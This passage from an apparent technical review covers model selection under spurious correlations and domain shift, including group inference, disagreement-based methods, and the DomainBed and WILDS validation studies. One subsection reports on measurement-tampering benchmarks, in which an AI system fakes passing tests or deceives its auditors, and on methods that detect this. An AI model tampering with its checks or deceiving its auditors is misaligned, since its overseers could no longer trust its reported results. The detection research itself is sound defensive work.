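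Selecting without group labels can even be better than selecting with incomplete ones. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts by joining a photograph, which determines the label, to a small picture below it. Both the type of small picture (a digit or an item of clothing) and its colour (red or green) were correlated with the label. They gave the methods group labels for the type but not the colour, and measured worst-group accuracy over all combinations. EVaLS did better when selecting by inferred environments than by the known groups. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, deep feature reweighting, which retrains on balanced groups, scored about 35 points lower with labels for type alone than with labels for both attributes. A model's own mistakes can reflect every shortcut it uses, including those that nobody recorded in the group labels.

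### Reweighting the validation set with inferred groups

Chen and colleagues inferred groups from the training data and used them to weight the validation examples. Their method, SCILL, starts with a reference model that is expected to rely on the shortcuts. It sorts the training examples by the reference model's prediction and keeps splitting them at the median until, within each group, the prediction no longer helps to tell the labels apart. Each example with label y in group g then gets the weight

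w = P(y) / P(y | g)

which makes the labels equally balanced in every group. To select a model, the researchers assign each validation example to the group with the nearest average prediction, copy the weight for its label, and compute weighted accuracy.

Suppose two labels are equally common overall, but 90% of the examples in one group have label 0. Those examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and the 10% with label 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each label-1 example counts nine times as much as a label-0 example. If a model always predicts 0 in this group, the weighting lowers its accuracy there from 90% to 50%.

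The table gives test accuracy on the coloured digits for three ways of forming the groups, all with the same training penalty.

| Groups | In-distribution selection | Reweighted selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCILL, trained reference model | 62.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL, true shortcut values | 61.1% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 51.0% | 63.6% |

Reweighted selection did as well as the oracle with SCILL's groups, but hardly better than ordinary in-distribution selection with EIIL's. Knowing exactly which examples follow the shortcut did not help. When Chen and colleagues used the true majority and minority examples as the two groups, reweighted selection gave 50.7%, the same as in-distribution selection.

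The formula for the weights suggests why. EIIL separates examples that follow the shortcut from those that break it, and on this dataset the two labels are almost equally common in both sets. P(y | g) is therefore close to P(y), so every weight is close to 1. An inferred grouping is useful only with a suitable score. If Chen and colleagues had measured accuracy on the minority set alone, as EVaLS effectively does, a model that relied on colour would have scored very badly.

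SCILL adds a setting, the threshold for when to stop splitting. Test accuracy with reweighted selection stayed between 67.5% and 67.9% for thresholds that produced six to nine groups, but fell to 61.9% with a stricter threshold that produced 15 groups. On the paper's natural-language task, where even oracle selection helped little, reweighted selection changed test accuracy by less than 2 points.

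### Perturbation sensitivity

Several methods for inferring which examples are in the minority use a model from early in training, before it has memorised those examples. The developer has to choose how early, usually using group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids this choice by using a fully trained model. The idea is that a network classifies typical examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples one by one, which makes its predictions for them more sensitive to perturbation.

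The procedure blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes. Together with the true label, this yes-or-no result gives four pseudo-groups for a two-class task. Kumar then retrains the network from its original starting point, drawing equally from each pseudo-group. On Waterbirds, the blur changed the following shares of predictions:

| Group | Images | Prediction changed |
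|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 70% of the minority images, but only 37% of the images it flagged belonged to a minority group. Even so, at these rates waterbirds on land would make up about 13% of the images drawn for retraining, up from 1.2%.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups. The method therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain available from group labels. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for landbirds on land and hardly at all for waterbirds on water.

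Kumar set the width of the blur to 21 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image, using the rule of thumb that the blur should destroy fine detail but preserve coarse structure and colour. He did not try other widths, and the paper does not describe how he chose the remaining training settings. It reports results from one seed on one dataset. The result shows that a useful signal can survive to the end of training, but it does not show that a developer could find the right blur for a new dataset without group labels.

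This method also rebalances training data, and it may not work for model selection. The test relies on the network having memorised the minority images. The network has not memorised any validation images, so it may confidently misclassify a waterbird on land both before and after blurring. A developer could train the network on the validation images too, but would then need other data to compare the candidate models.

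### How far to trust success on Waterbirds

The optimal-transport method of Jo and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds when they selected models by mean validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% with group labels. This appears to contradict the evidence that average accuracy is a poor criterion for selecting them.

Selecting by mean accuracy on the official validation split does not avoid group information, because the split is balanced by background within each class, which gives the two minority groups half of the weight. Jo and colleagues also used these balanced images as the reference set for the training weights, which they compute separately for each class.

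The 1.6-point difference is therefore between two ways of using data that someone had already balanced with group labels. Jo and colleagues appropriately claim only that their method can do without group labels when the validation data represents the test distribution. Their search on Waterbirds also covered only two values for the sharpness of the weights and four for the maximum weight, so even a poor selection criterion could do only limited harm.

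When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used truly in-distribution selection, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was much lower, at 44.5%, although their smaller network and the different method may explain part of the gap.

Two studies of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits a network's last layer, allow a closer comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues used true groups to balance the data for refitting. Yang and colleagues used the same type of network but, without group labels, balanced the classes instead. On the official Waterbirds split, balancing the classes also balances the groups, because each class has equal numbers of both backgrounds. On CelebA, men still make up 6% of the blond images after the classes are balanced.

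| DFR, worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| With group labels (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Without group labels | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| Difference | 3.9 | 14.6 |

Group labels appear to matter nearly four times as much on CelebA as on Waterbirds, probably because the official Waterbirds split provides much of the information that the labels would. Some of the difference may come from the two studies' training settings.

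CelebA is therefore a better test of methods that claim to need no group labels, since its validation set has the training proportions. Three of the methods have results on both datasets:

| Method | Selection criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR with balanced classes | Worst class | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| EVaLS | Worst inferred environment | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| uLA | Worst cell | 86.1% | 86.5% |

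The methods rank in opposite orders on Waterbirds and CelebA. The method that relies only on class labels scores best on Waterbirds, where the validation split is already balanced by background, but loses 15 points on CelebA, where the split is not balanced. The methods that infer groups lose much less. Because the methods also train differently, these results cannot be used to rank the selection criteria.

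### Mistakes that do not come from a shortcut

Inferring groups always requires some outside assumption. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm cannot infer them from the training data without some knowledge of the spurious correlation. For example, labelled photographs alone do not determine whether the developer wants to classify birds or backgrounds. The methods above assume that an ordinary or deliberately simple model will learn the shortcut, so that its mistakes, high losses or fragile predictions indicate which examples belong to minority groups.

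Wrong labels undermine this assumption, because a correct prediction on a mislabelled image also counts as a mistake. Jo and colleagues tested a method that refits the last layer with more weight on examples the first model finds difficult. When they flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, the method's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. That experiment concerned training, but wrong labels cause the same problem when validation groups are inferred. Suppose a biased classifier responds only to the background, which matches the bird in 95% of images, and 5% of the validation labels are wrong. Half of the images where its prediction differs from the label would then be mislabelled majority images, and a model that recognised every bird would score only 50% on this set.

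A developer can check the assumption by looking at a few dozen of the images where the label and the biased prediction disagree. If many of them share an unusual background or another attribute, the developer has probably found a shortcut and can label that attribute directly. If most are mislabelled or blurred, a low score on them is not evidence of a shortcut, and worst-class accuracy may be the safer criterion.

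## What if no labelled example breaks the correlation?

When every labelled example fits the shortcut, a model that learned the intended concept and a model that learned the shortcut can get the same score, however large the validation set is. Unlabelled data from deployment can reveal the two possible meanings of the labels, and a few new labels can then settle which one the developer intended. Unlabelled data can also guide the choice of checkpoint and hyperparameters, provided the developer has a reasonable idea of how often the two meanings conflict.

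### Two perfect classifiers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the ground both label every image correctly. This is a complete spurious correlation, the case p = 0 in the accuracy formula. The dataset has no labelled image that would distinguish the two classifiers, such as a photograph of a cow in a desert.

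Most remedies for spurious correlations need labelled examples that break the correlation. Reweighting cannot help without them, because the groups it would upweight are empty. JTT uses a first model's mistakes to find minority examples, but as Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues point out in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), a model that follows the shortcut classifies all of this data correctly. Inferring validation groups from a biased classifier's mistakes fails for the same reason.

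### Benchmarks without counterexamples

Researchers usually create a complete correlation by deleting the counterexamples from an existing dataset. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this with restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not. It uses 4,038 examples for training and 4,279 counterexamples for testing. *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans, applies the same idea to validation data. In both the training and validation sets, all positive scans share one property and all negative scans share another. A model that relies on these properties can do well on both sets and much worse on the test set, which lacks the correlation.

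Lee and colleagues, who developed the DivDis method, removed the minority groups from the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They used the original validation images and sentences, without their labels, as examples of the target data (the data the model will be used on). The table gives worst-group test accuracy on two of these benchmarks.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
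| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

ERM does far worse than guessing on Waterbirds because it labels most birds by their background. DivDis also had the unlabelled target data and 16 target labels, which ERM did not, so the comparison shows how much that information helps when the training set has no counterexamples.

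The CelebA results were less uniform. Lee and colleagues made four versions of the dataset from different pairs of attributes, and DivDis scored between 67.1% and 85.6% on them. When the label was wavy hair and the spurious attribute was high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1%, below both ERM (71.9%) and group DRO (83.7%). ERM apparently favoured the intended attribute in that version.

The company Aligned AI built a benchmark from faces with a word written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD, so the labels could refer to either the expression or the text. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word, and the validation set has equal numbers of each. An algorithm must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, and its score is their average accuracy. If both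 classify by the word, they get 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so an algorithm can score 75% without separating the two features. The group-balanced, labelled validation set measures success well, but a developer facing a complete correlation in practice would not have such a set.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Three methods train several classifiers to make the same predictions on the labelled data and different predictions on unlabelled target data. If one classifier uses the background, another can fit the labelled images and still predict differently on the target images by using the bird.

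DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, trains one feature extractor with two or more final layers, called heads. Each head learns the labelled data in the ordinary way. On the target data, DivDis also minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target examples on which one head predicts a and the other predicts b. Mutual information is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. An optional third term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected one, so that a head cannot minimise the loss by giving every image the same label.

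D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate models one after another. The first is an ordinary ERM model. The second learns the same labelled data, with an added penalty on each target example:

A = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models are 99% confident in opposite classes, the penalty is 0.02. If they are 99% confident in the same class, it is 3.92.

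Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement on only some of the target data. With two heads, ACE works as follows:

1. Train both heads on the labelled data.
2. For each target image, multiply the heads' probabilities to estimate how likely they are to answer "landbird, waterbird" and how likely they are to answer "waterbird, landbird".
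3. For each of these two combinations, take the k images where it is most likely. The developer sets k by assuming a minimum share of target images on which the concepts conflict.
4. Train the heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently, and leave the other target images alone.
5. Repeat the selection on every batch, raising the assumed share from zero to its final value over the course of training.

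The heads start with small accidental differences, and ACE amplifies the largest of them.

### How often do the concepts conflict?

The mix rate is the fraction of target examples on which the two concepts give different labels:

r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x))

where C₁ is the intended concept, C₂ is the shortcut, and x is a random target example. The official Waterbirds validation split, with its balanced backgrounds, has a mix rate of 50%.

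Daniels and colleagues worked out when the correct pair of classifiers minimises each loss. The second column applies their results to an invented set of 1,000 target images, half of them waterbirds and half with water behind the bird.

| Method | Disagreement that minimises the loss | Mix rate assumed |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | About 500 images | 50% |
| D-BAT | All 1,000 images | 100% |
| ACE, minimum set to 10% | At least 100 images, 50 of each kind | 10% or more |

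Suppose the true mix rate is 10%, with 50 landbirds on water and 50 waterbirds on land. The correct classifiers should disagree on only these 100 images. DivDis penalises them because their answers are still strongly related, and D-BAT penalises them on each of the 900 images where they rightly agree. ACE does not penalise them, but it would have if the developer had set the minimum to 50%.

The mix rate that DivDis requires depends on the class proportions, so it is not always 50%. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of target examples that the two concepts assign to class 1, the required rate is q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). On a version of CelebA with a mix rate of 75%, the class proportions happen to make the required rate 75% as well.

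DivDis and D-BAT came out at almost the same time, and each paper criticises the other approach. Lee and colleagues argue that simple disagreement is a poor goal, because a classifier that reverses another's answers on the target data still relies on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that two classifiers with exactly opposite answers have maximum mutual information, so DivDis treats them as if they were not diverse at all. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that each method works only within a certain range of mix rates. On a simple two-dimensional task, they proved that D-BAT recovers the intended classifier at a mix rate of 100% and that a sequential version of DivDis does so at 50%. On images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck, accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix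 rate moved away from each method's best.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that the best choice depended on the unlabelled data. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement. A developer therefore has at least as many candidates to compare as in ordinary training, but cannot compare them by labelled accuracy.

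Daniels and colleagues tested all three methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a 10% minimum did best at a mix rate of 10%, and ACE with a 50% minimum did best at 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts.

When labelled counterexamples exist, disagreement is a weak substitute for them. On the ordinary Waterbirds training set, which has 240 counterexamples, ACE with a 50% minimum reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% and DivDis reached 67.7%, compared with 51.1% for ERM. LaBonte and colleagues reached 90.4% by retraining the last layer on about 33 labelled images per minority group.

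### Selecting with labelled and unlabelled data together

Each of these methods adds hyperparameters, such as the weight of the disagreement term. Lee and colleagues suggest tuning DivDis on labelled source data, which is held-out data with the same correlation as the training set. In their hyperparameter search on Waterbirds, average source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target data. But they used the ordinary Waterbirds data, which contains counterexamples. Daniels and colleagues expect the relationship to disappear when the correlation is complete, because a model that uses only the shortcut can then reach perfect source accuracy.

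They propose selecting by total validation loss instead. This is the ordinary loss on held-out source examples plus the disagreement loss on held-out target examples, which need no labels. Both losses have equal weight, whatever weight the developer used in training, and the assumed minimum mix rate stays fixed, so the totals are comparable.

Suppose two invented candidates for the bird task each have two heads that are always 99% confident. Both of candidate Q's heads classify by the background, while candidate R has one head that classifies by the background and one that classifies by the bird. The target data contains enough conflicts to meet the assumed minimum.

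| | Source loss | Target loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: both heads use the background | 0.02 | 9.23 | 9.25 |
| R: one head for each concept | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The source loss is the same for both. ACE's target loss is high for Q because it is low only when the heads give conflicting answers on some images, and Q's heads never do. For each of the two conflicting combinations, one of Q's heads is confidently wrong, which gives a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6.

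In an appendix, Daniels and colleagues compared both criteria with test error on five datasets, using three seeds for each configuration. They measured test error on both the shortcut and the intended concept.

| Method | Total validation loss | Source loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Tracks test accuracy almost perfectly | Anti-correlated with performance |
| DivDis | Depends on the mix rate | Uncorrelated with performance |
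| D-BAT | Depends on the mix rate | Strongly correlated with performance |

For ACE, choosing the candidate with the best labelled score tends to give a worse model, possibly because separating the two heads slightly lowers accuracy on the source data. The candidates with the lowest source loss would then be those whose heads have hardly separated. D-BAT probably behaves differently because its loss pushes the classifiers to disagree everywhere, which is usually too much. A low source loss may then indicate that this pressure has not yet damaged the classifiers. When Daniels and colleagues selected D-BAT models by total validation loss on the ordinary Waterbirds data, the results were extremely poor.

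The correlations seem to describe mainly the choice of checkpoint, because the researchers left out the one dataset on which they did not use early stopping. They also come from a method whose loss suits the target data. Any confident disagreement lowers the total validation loss, whatever its cause. R's total loss could be just as low if its second head relied on an irrelevant property that varies only in the target images. Daniels and colleagues list this as a fundamental limitation of the approach.

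### Where oracle labels still enter

ACE needs no target labels for training or for computing its validation loss, but its evaluation uses them in two places. After training, nothing indicates which head has learned the bird and which the background, so Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match heads to concepts. They did the same for the other methods, which keeps the comparison fair, but a developer would need some labels or other outside knowledge to match the heads.

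Labels also influenced their rule for setting the minimum mix rate. As the assumed minimum rises, ACE's validation loss should stay about the same until the minimum exceeds the true rate, and then increase. A developer can therefore train with several values and keep the highest one that does not raise the loss much. This gave a very strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers chose the cutoff for "much" (the 20th percentile of the estimated validation losses) after seeing the true mix rates and test results. They call the choice ad hoc, and no one has shown that it works on other data.

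A less visible choice is whether ACE selects a fixed number of images for each kind of conflict or pools the two kinds. Separate selection worked better on balanced datasets, pooling worked better on unbalanced ones, and the differences in accuracy were large. Developers cannot be sure which to use if they don't know whether landbirds on water are about as common as waterbirds on land.

D-BAT's published results depend more heavily on labels. On its three artificial datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues used oracle selection, choosing the better of the two models by its accuracy on validation data in which the shortcut was random. The selected model reached 94.8% on images that join a digit to a piece of clothing, against 52.9% for ERM. Accuracy also depended on the choice of unlabelled images. On images that join a digit to a car or truck, it was 73.3% with unlabelled target images, but 58.0%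 when the unlabelled images showed other objects, such as frogs and cats.

### Choosing a classifier with a few labels

Once training has produced one classifier for each concept, the developer only has to choose between them. Suppose one classifier recognises the bird perfectly, the other recognises the background perfectly, and 10% of the target images show a bird on the "wrong" background. A label helps the developer choose only if it belongs to one of these mismatched images. If the developer labels m randomly chosen images, the chance of getting at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.9^m, which is 65% for 10 labels and 95% for 29.

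It is much cheaper to label images on which the classifiers disagree. Lee and colleagues rank the target images by the difference between the heads' predictions, label the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. If both classifiers are perfect at their own concept, one label is enough. Suppose instead that the bird classifier is right on only 80% of the images where the two disagree. There are only two labels, so the background classifier is right on the other 20%. If the labelled images are a random sample of these disagreements, a majority vote chooses correctly with the following probability:

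| Labelled disagreements | Chance of choosing the bird classifier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 9 | 98% |

These few images form a validation set made up almost entirely of counterexamples. The developer can use them to choose a classifier but not to estimate its accuracy in deployment, because the developer deliberately picked images on which the classifiers disagreed.

Lee and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for randomly chosen labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

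m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the next best. In the example with perfect classifiers, Δ is 0.1, and the formula asks for about 880 labels for 95% confidence. The direct calculation needs only 29, so the guarantee is far too cautious to use as a labelling budget.

In the DivDis experiments, one well-chosen label was enough on the images that join a digit to a car or truck, and about 32 random ones did as well. On Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlations, DivDis with four target labels beat both adding 128 labelled target examples to ERM's training data and retraining the last layer on them. This appears to reverse the usual advantage of retraining over selection, but DivDis had also learned from the unlabelled target data.

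A developer with a single model might instead label the images that the model classifies with the least confidence. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show why this can fail. A model that relies on the background classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird with high confidence, so this method will not select the image for labelling. The images it does select are often ones the model already classifies correctly. They recommend averaging the model's uncertainty over each source of data, such as a camera or a region, and labelling examples from the sources with the highest averages. In their experiments, this gave better worst-group accuracy than standard ways of choosing examples to label.

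Sometimes the developer can choose a head without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head. On the joined images, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right one. This works when the two concepts occupy different parts of the image, and would be harder for concepts that overlap, such as hair colour and hair texture.

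### Detecting faked evidence of success

A complete correlation can also arise when people judge an AI system's work by measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that might manipulate the measurements instead of doing the task, such as a coding model that forces its tests to pass. On simple cases that people understand, the measurements are right, so "the task succeeded" and "every measurement is positive" always agree. They may differ on harder cases, but no one has labels showing where.

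One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. When all three are positive, the example is a real positive if the diamond is there, and a fake positive if the diamond is gone but the program has altered the checks, for instance by adding a rock as hard as a diamond. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which are fake positives. Another dataset contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit but sometimes deceives its auditors instead. The score is the AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

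Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to these two datasets, using the trusted examples as labelled data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data. They tuned both methods by validation loss. All the measurements are positive whenever the task has really succeeded, so the concepts can conflict in only one direction. The right head is therefore the one that predicts "no" when the two heads disagree, and it can be identified without any target labels.

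A probe for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored below the probe but well above the simple baselines, with DivDis between ACE and those baselines. The probe learns from untrusted cases with both positive and negative measurements, which suggest a failed attempt at tampering. ACE doesn't use the measurements on untrusted data, so it could still work against a system that never leaves such traces.

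The test was favourable to ACE in that Daniels and colleagues set the minimum mix rate to 10%, which roughly matched the share of fake positives among the untrusted examples. They did not report how well ACE detects much rarer tampering, for which that minimum would be too high. The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones, so the two heads could learn to disagree about difficulty instead of tampering.

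The datasets are also artificial. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the examples instead of training a system to tamper, and they call the diamond dataset their least realistic. On their most realistic dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, none of their specialised methods clearly improved on simple baselines. Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE on that dataset.

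## Does the advice extend to entirely new domains?

The advice extends only partly to entirely new domains. A group-balanced validation set needs labelled examples from every group that matters in deployment, and the developer has none from a hospital or camera they have never seen. They can still choose between in-distribution validation and holding out one of the available domains for validation, such as one of several hospitals. On most benchmarks, the two approaches give average test accuracies within one or two percentage points of each other, and neither is consistently better.

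### Changed proportions and new domains

*WILDS* describes both kinds of shift in the same terms. A domain d is a source of data, such as one hospital, with its own distribution P_d over inputs and labels. The training and test distributions are mixtures of domains:

P_train = Σ q_d P_d and P_test = Σ r_d P_d

where q_d and r_d are the domain's shares of the training and test data. In a subpopulation shift, q_d is positive wherever r_d is. In domain generalisation, the test domains are all new, so q_d = 0 wherever r_d is positive.

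Weighting cannot make up for a missing domain, just as it cannot for a missing group. A developer with images from three hospitals can weight the hospitals equally, but no weighting will yield an estimate of performance at a fourth hospital with a different scanner. A balanced validation set may still help if a known shortcut also causes errors in the new domain. For example, a classifier that fails on known images of waterbirds on land will probably also fail at a new site where waterbirds often stand on grass. But validation on the balanced set cannot reveal a shortcut that works in all the known domains and fails only in the new one.

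Some problems combine the two shifts. In FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, the test images come from the same world regions as the training images but from later years. A developer can balance the validation set by region, but can't include images from future years.

### Holding out a domain in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with several domains each. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. DomainBed hides one domain for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every domain. The researchers compared three ways to choose hyperparameters:

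1. Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain, pools these examples, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is in-distribution validation.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models with the same hyperparameters, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The developer picks the hyperparameters with the best mean score and retrains on all the training domains.
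3. Oracle selection uses labelled examples from the test domain.

The first method assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. The second assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, come from one wider population, so that success on one unseen domain predicts success on another.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each of nine training methods and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks. The table gives test accuracy for ERM.

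| Dataset | What differs between domains | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
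| TerraIncognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Mean | | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Training-domain validation was 3.2 points better on average, but most of that lead came from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, its lead shrinks to 0.8 points for ERM and ranges from 0.2 to 2.5 points across the nine training methods.

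Coloured MNIST has only three domains, and the link between colour and label is reversed in one of them. After the developer hides the test domain and holds out another, only one domain remains for training, and it contains no evidence that the link can change. The held-out score depends mostly on whether colour predicts the same label in the training and held-out domains. This probably explains why leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

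Training-domain validation is also unsafe on such data because it can hide the benefit of a better training method. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. With training-domain validation on Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. The search had produced better IRM models, but training-domain validation did not select them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a similar mismatch on datasets where correlations change between domains, and attributes it to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

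Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection method relies on an assumption about the new domain that the developer cannot test, and they do not conclude that training-domain validation is the right method. They also argue that anyone who proposes a training method should say how to choose its hyperparameters. Yu and colleagues take a similar position, using training-domain validation because it keeps comparisons fair but doubting that it is the best guide.

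### Why *WILDS* favours a separate validation domain

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, who built *WILDS*, found that validating on a separate domain worked about as well as in-distribution validation, or better. Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, cite their work as evidence that such validation sets help developers choose hyperparameters that generalise better. Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement with DomainBed.

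With the Camelyon17 tissue images in *WILDS*, developers train on three hospitals, validate on a fourth and test on a fifth. They can therefore score every checkpoint of the network they intend to deploy. Leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed instead scores substitute networks trained on fewer domains. For a PACS model that will be tested on sketches, each substitute learns from two styles and the final model from three. The best weight decay or learning rate for two styles may not be the best for three.

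Datasets also differ in how many domains they contain and how similar those domains are. The wildlife dataset in *WILDS* has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, so a developer can hold out dozens of cameras and expect them to resemble new ones. PACS has only three image styles for training, and accuracy on cartoons may be a poor predictor of accuracy on photographs.

A model cannot train on a domain that is set aside for validation, and the *WILDS* comparison does not measure the effect of this loss. It excludes the fourth hospital from training whichever validation set the developer uses. A developer who relied on in-distribution validation could train on that hospital as well, and the extra variety might help more than a better choice of model. DomainBed includes this benefit, because the final model trains on all the available domains under either rule. The *WILDS* results therefore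 apply most directly to a developer who has already set a domain aside, and the DomainBed results to one who is still deciding how to use a fixed collection of domains.

### Accuracy on the line

The best argument for in-distribution validation comes from comparisons of many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy nearly always had higher OOD accuracy too, and that the relationship was close to a straight line after a change of scale. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the property as

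|Φ⁻¹(A_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(A_OOD(f))| ≤ ε for every model f

where A_ID(f) and A_OOD(f) are the model's two accuracies, a is a constant, and ε is the largest deviation from the line. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

Suppose a = 2 and every model lies exactly on the line. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy then has about 74% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% has about 79%. OOD accuracy is much lower, but the models rank in the same order on both measures, so the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is also the best one OOD.

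When models deviate from the line, their order is certain only if their transformed in-distribution accuracies differ by more than 2ε. For accuracies of 90% and 95% that difference is 0.36, but for 95.0% and 95.2% it is only 0.02. A correlation that is strong across hundreds of different models can therefore still be unreliable for choosing among the top few. The line is more useful for choosing between architectures or kinds of pretraining than between nearly tied checkpoints.

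In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) summarise Mania and Sra's explanation of when models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fall on a line. This happens if individual examples are about as likely in both distributions and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. A new hospital with similar patients may meet both conditions. A shortcut that reverses between domains violates the second, because a weaker model that ignores the shortcut will be right on the examples that the stronger model gets wrong by relying on it.

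In a larger study, Wenzel and colleagues found a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on only some datasets. Teney and colleagues group that study's results into four patterns and add a fifth that Wenzel and colleagues did not find. The last column of the table shows how each pattern affects model selection.

| Pattern across models | Example | Use of the in-distribution score |
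|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies rise together | DomainNet, clip art and sketches | Ranks models well |
| Similar in-distribution accuracy, varied OOD accuracy | PACS, sketches and photographs | Cannot separate the models |
| Low OOD accuracy for every model | DomainNet, infographics and quick drawings | No good model to find |
| No clear trend | TerraIncognita, two camera locations | Weak guide |
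| OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises | Camelyon17, classifiers on one pretrained network | Favours the wrong model |

### When more in-distribution accuracy means less elsewhere

Teney and colleagues found the fifth pattern by comparing more closely related models. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs with ten seeds each, producing 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, longer retraining raised accuracy slightly on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new one in nearly every case.

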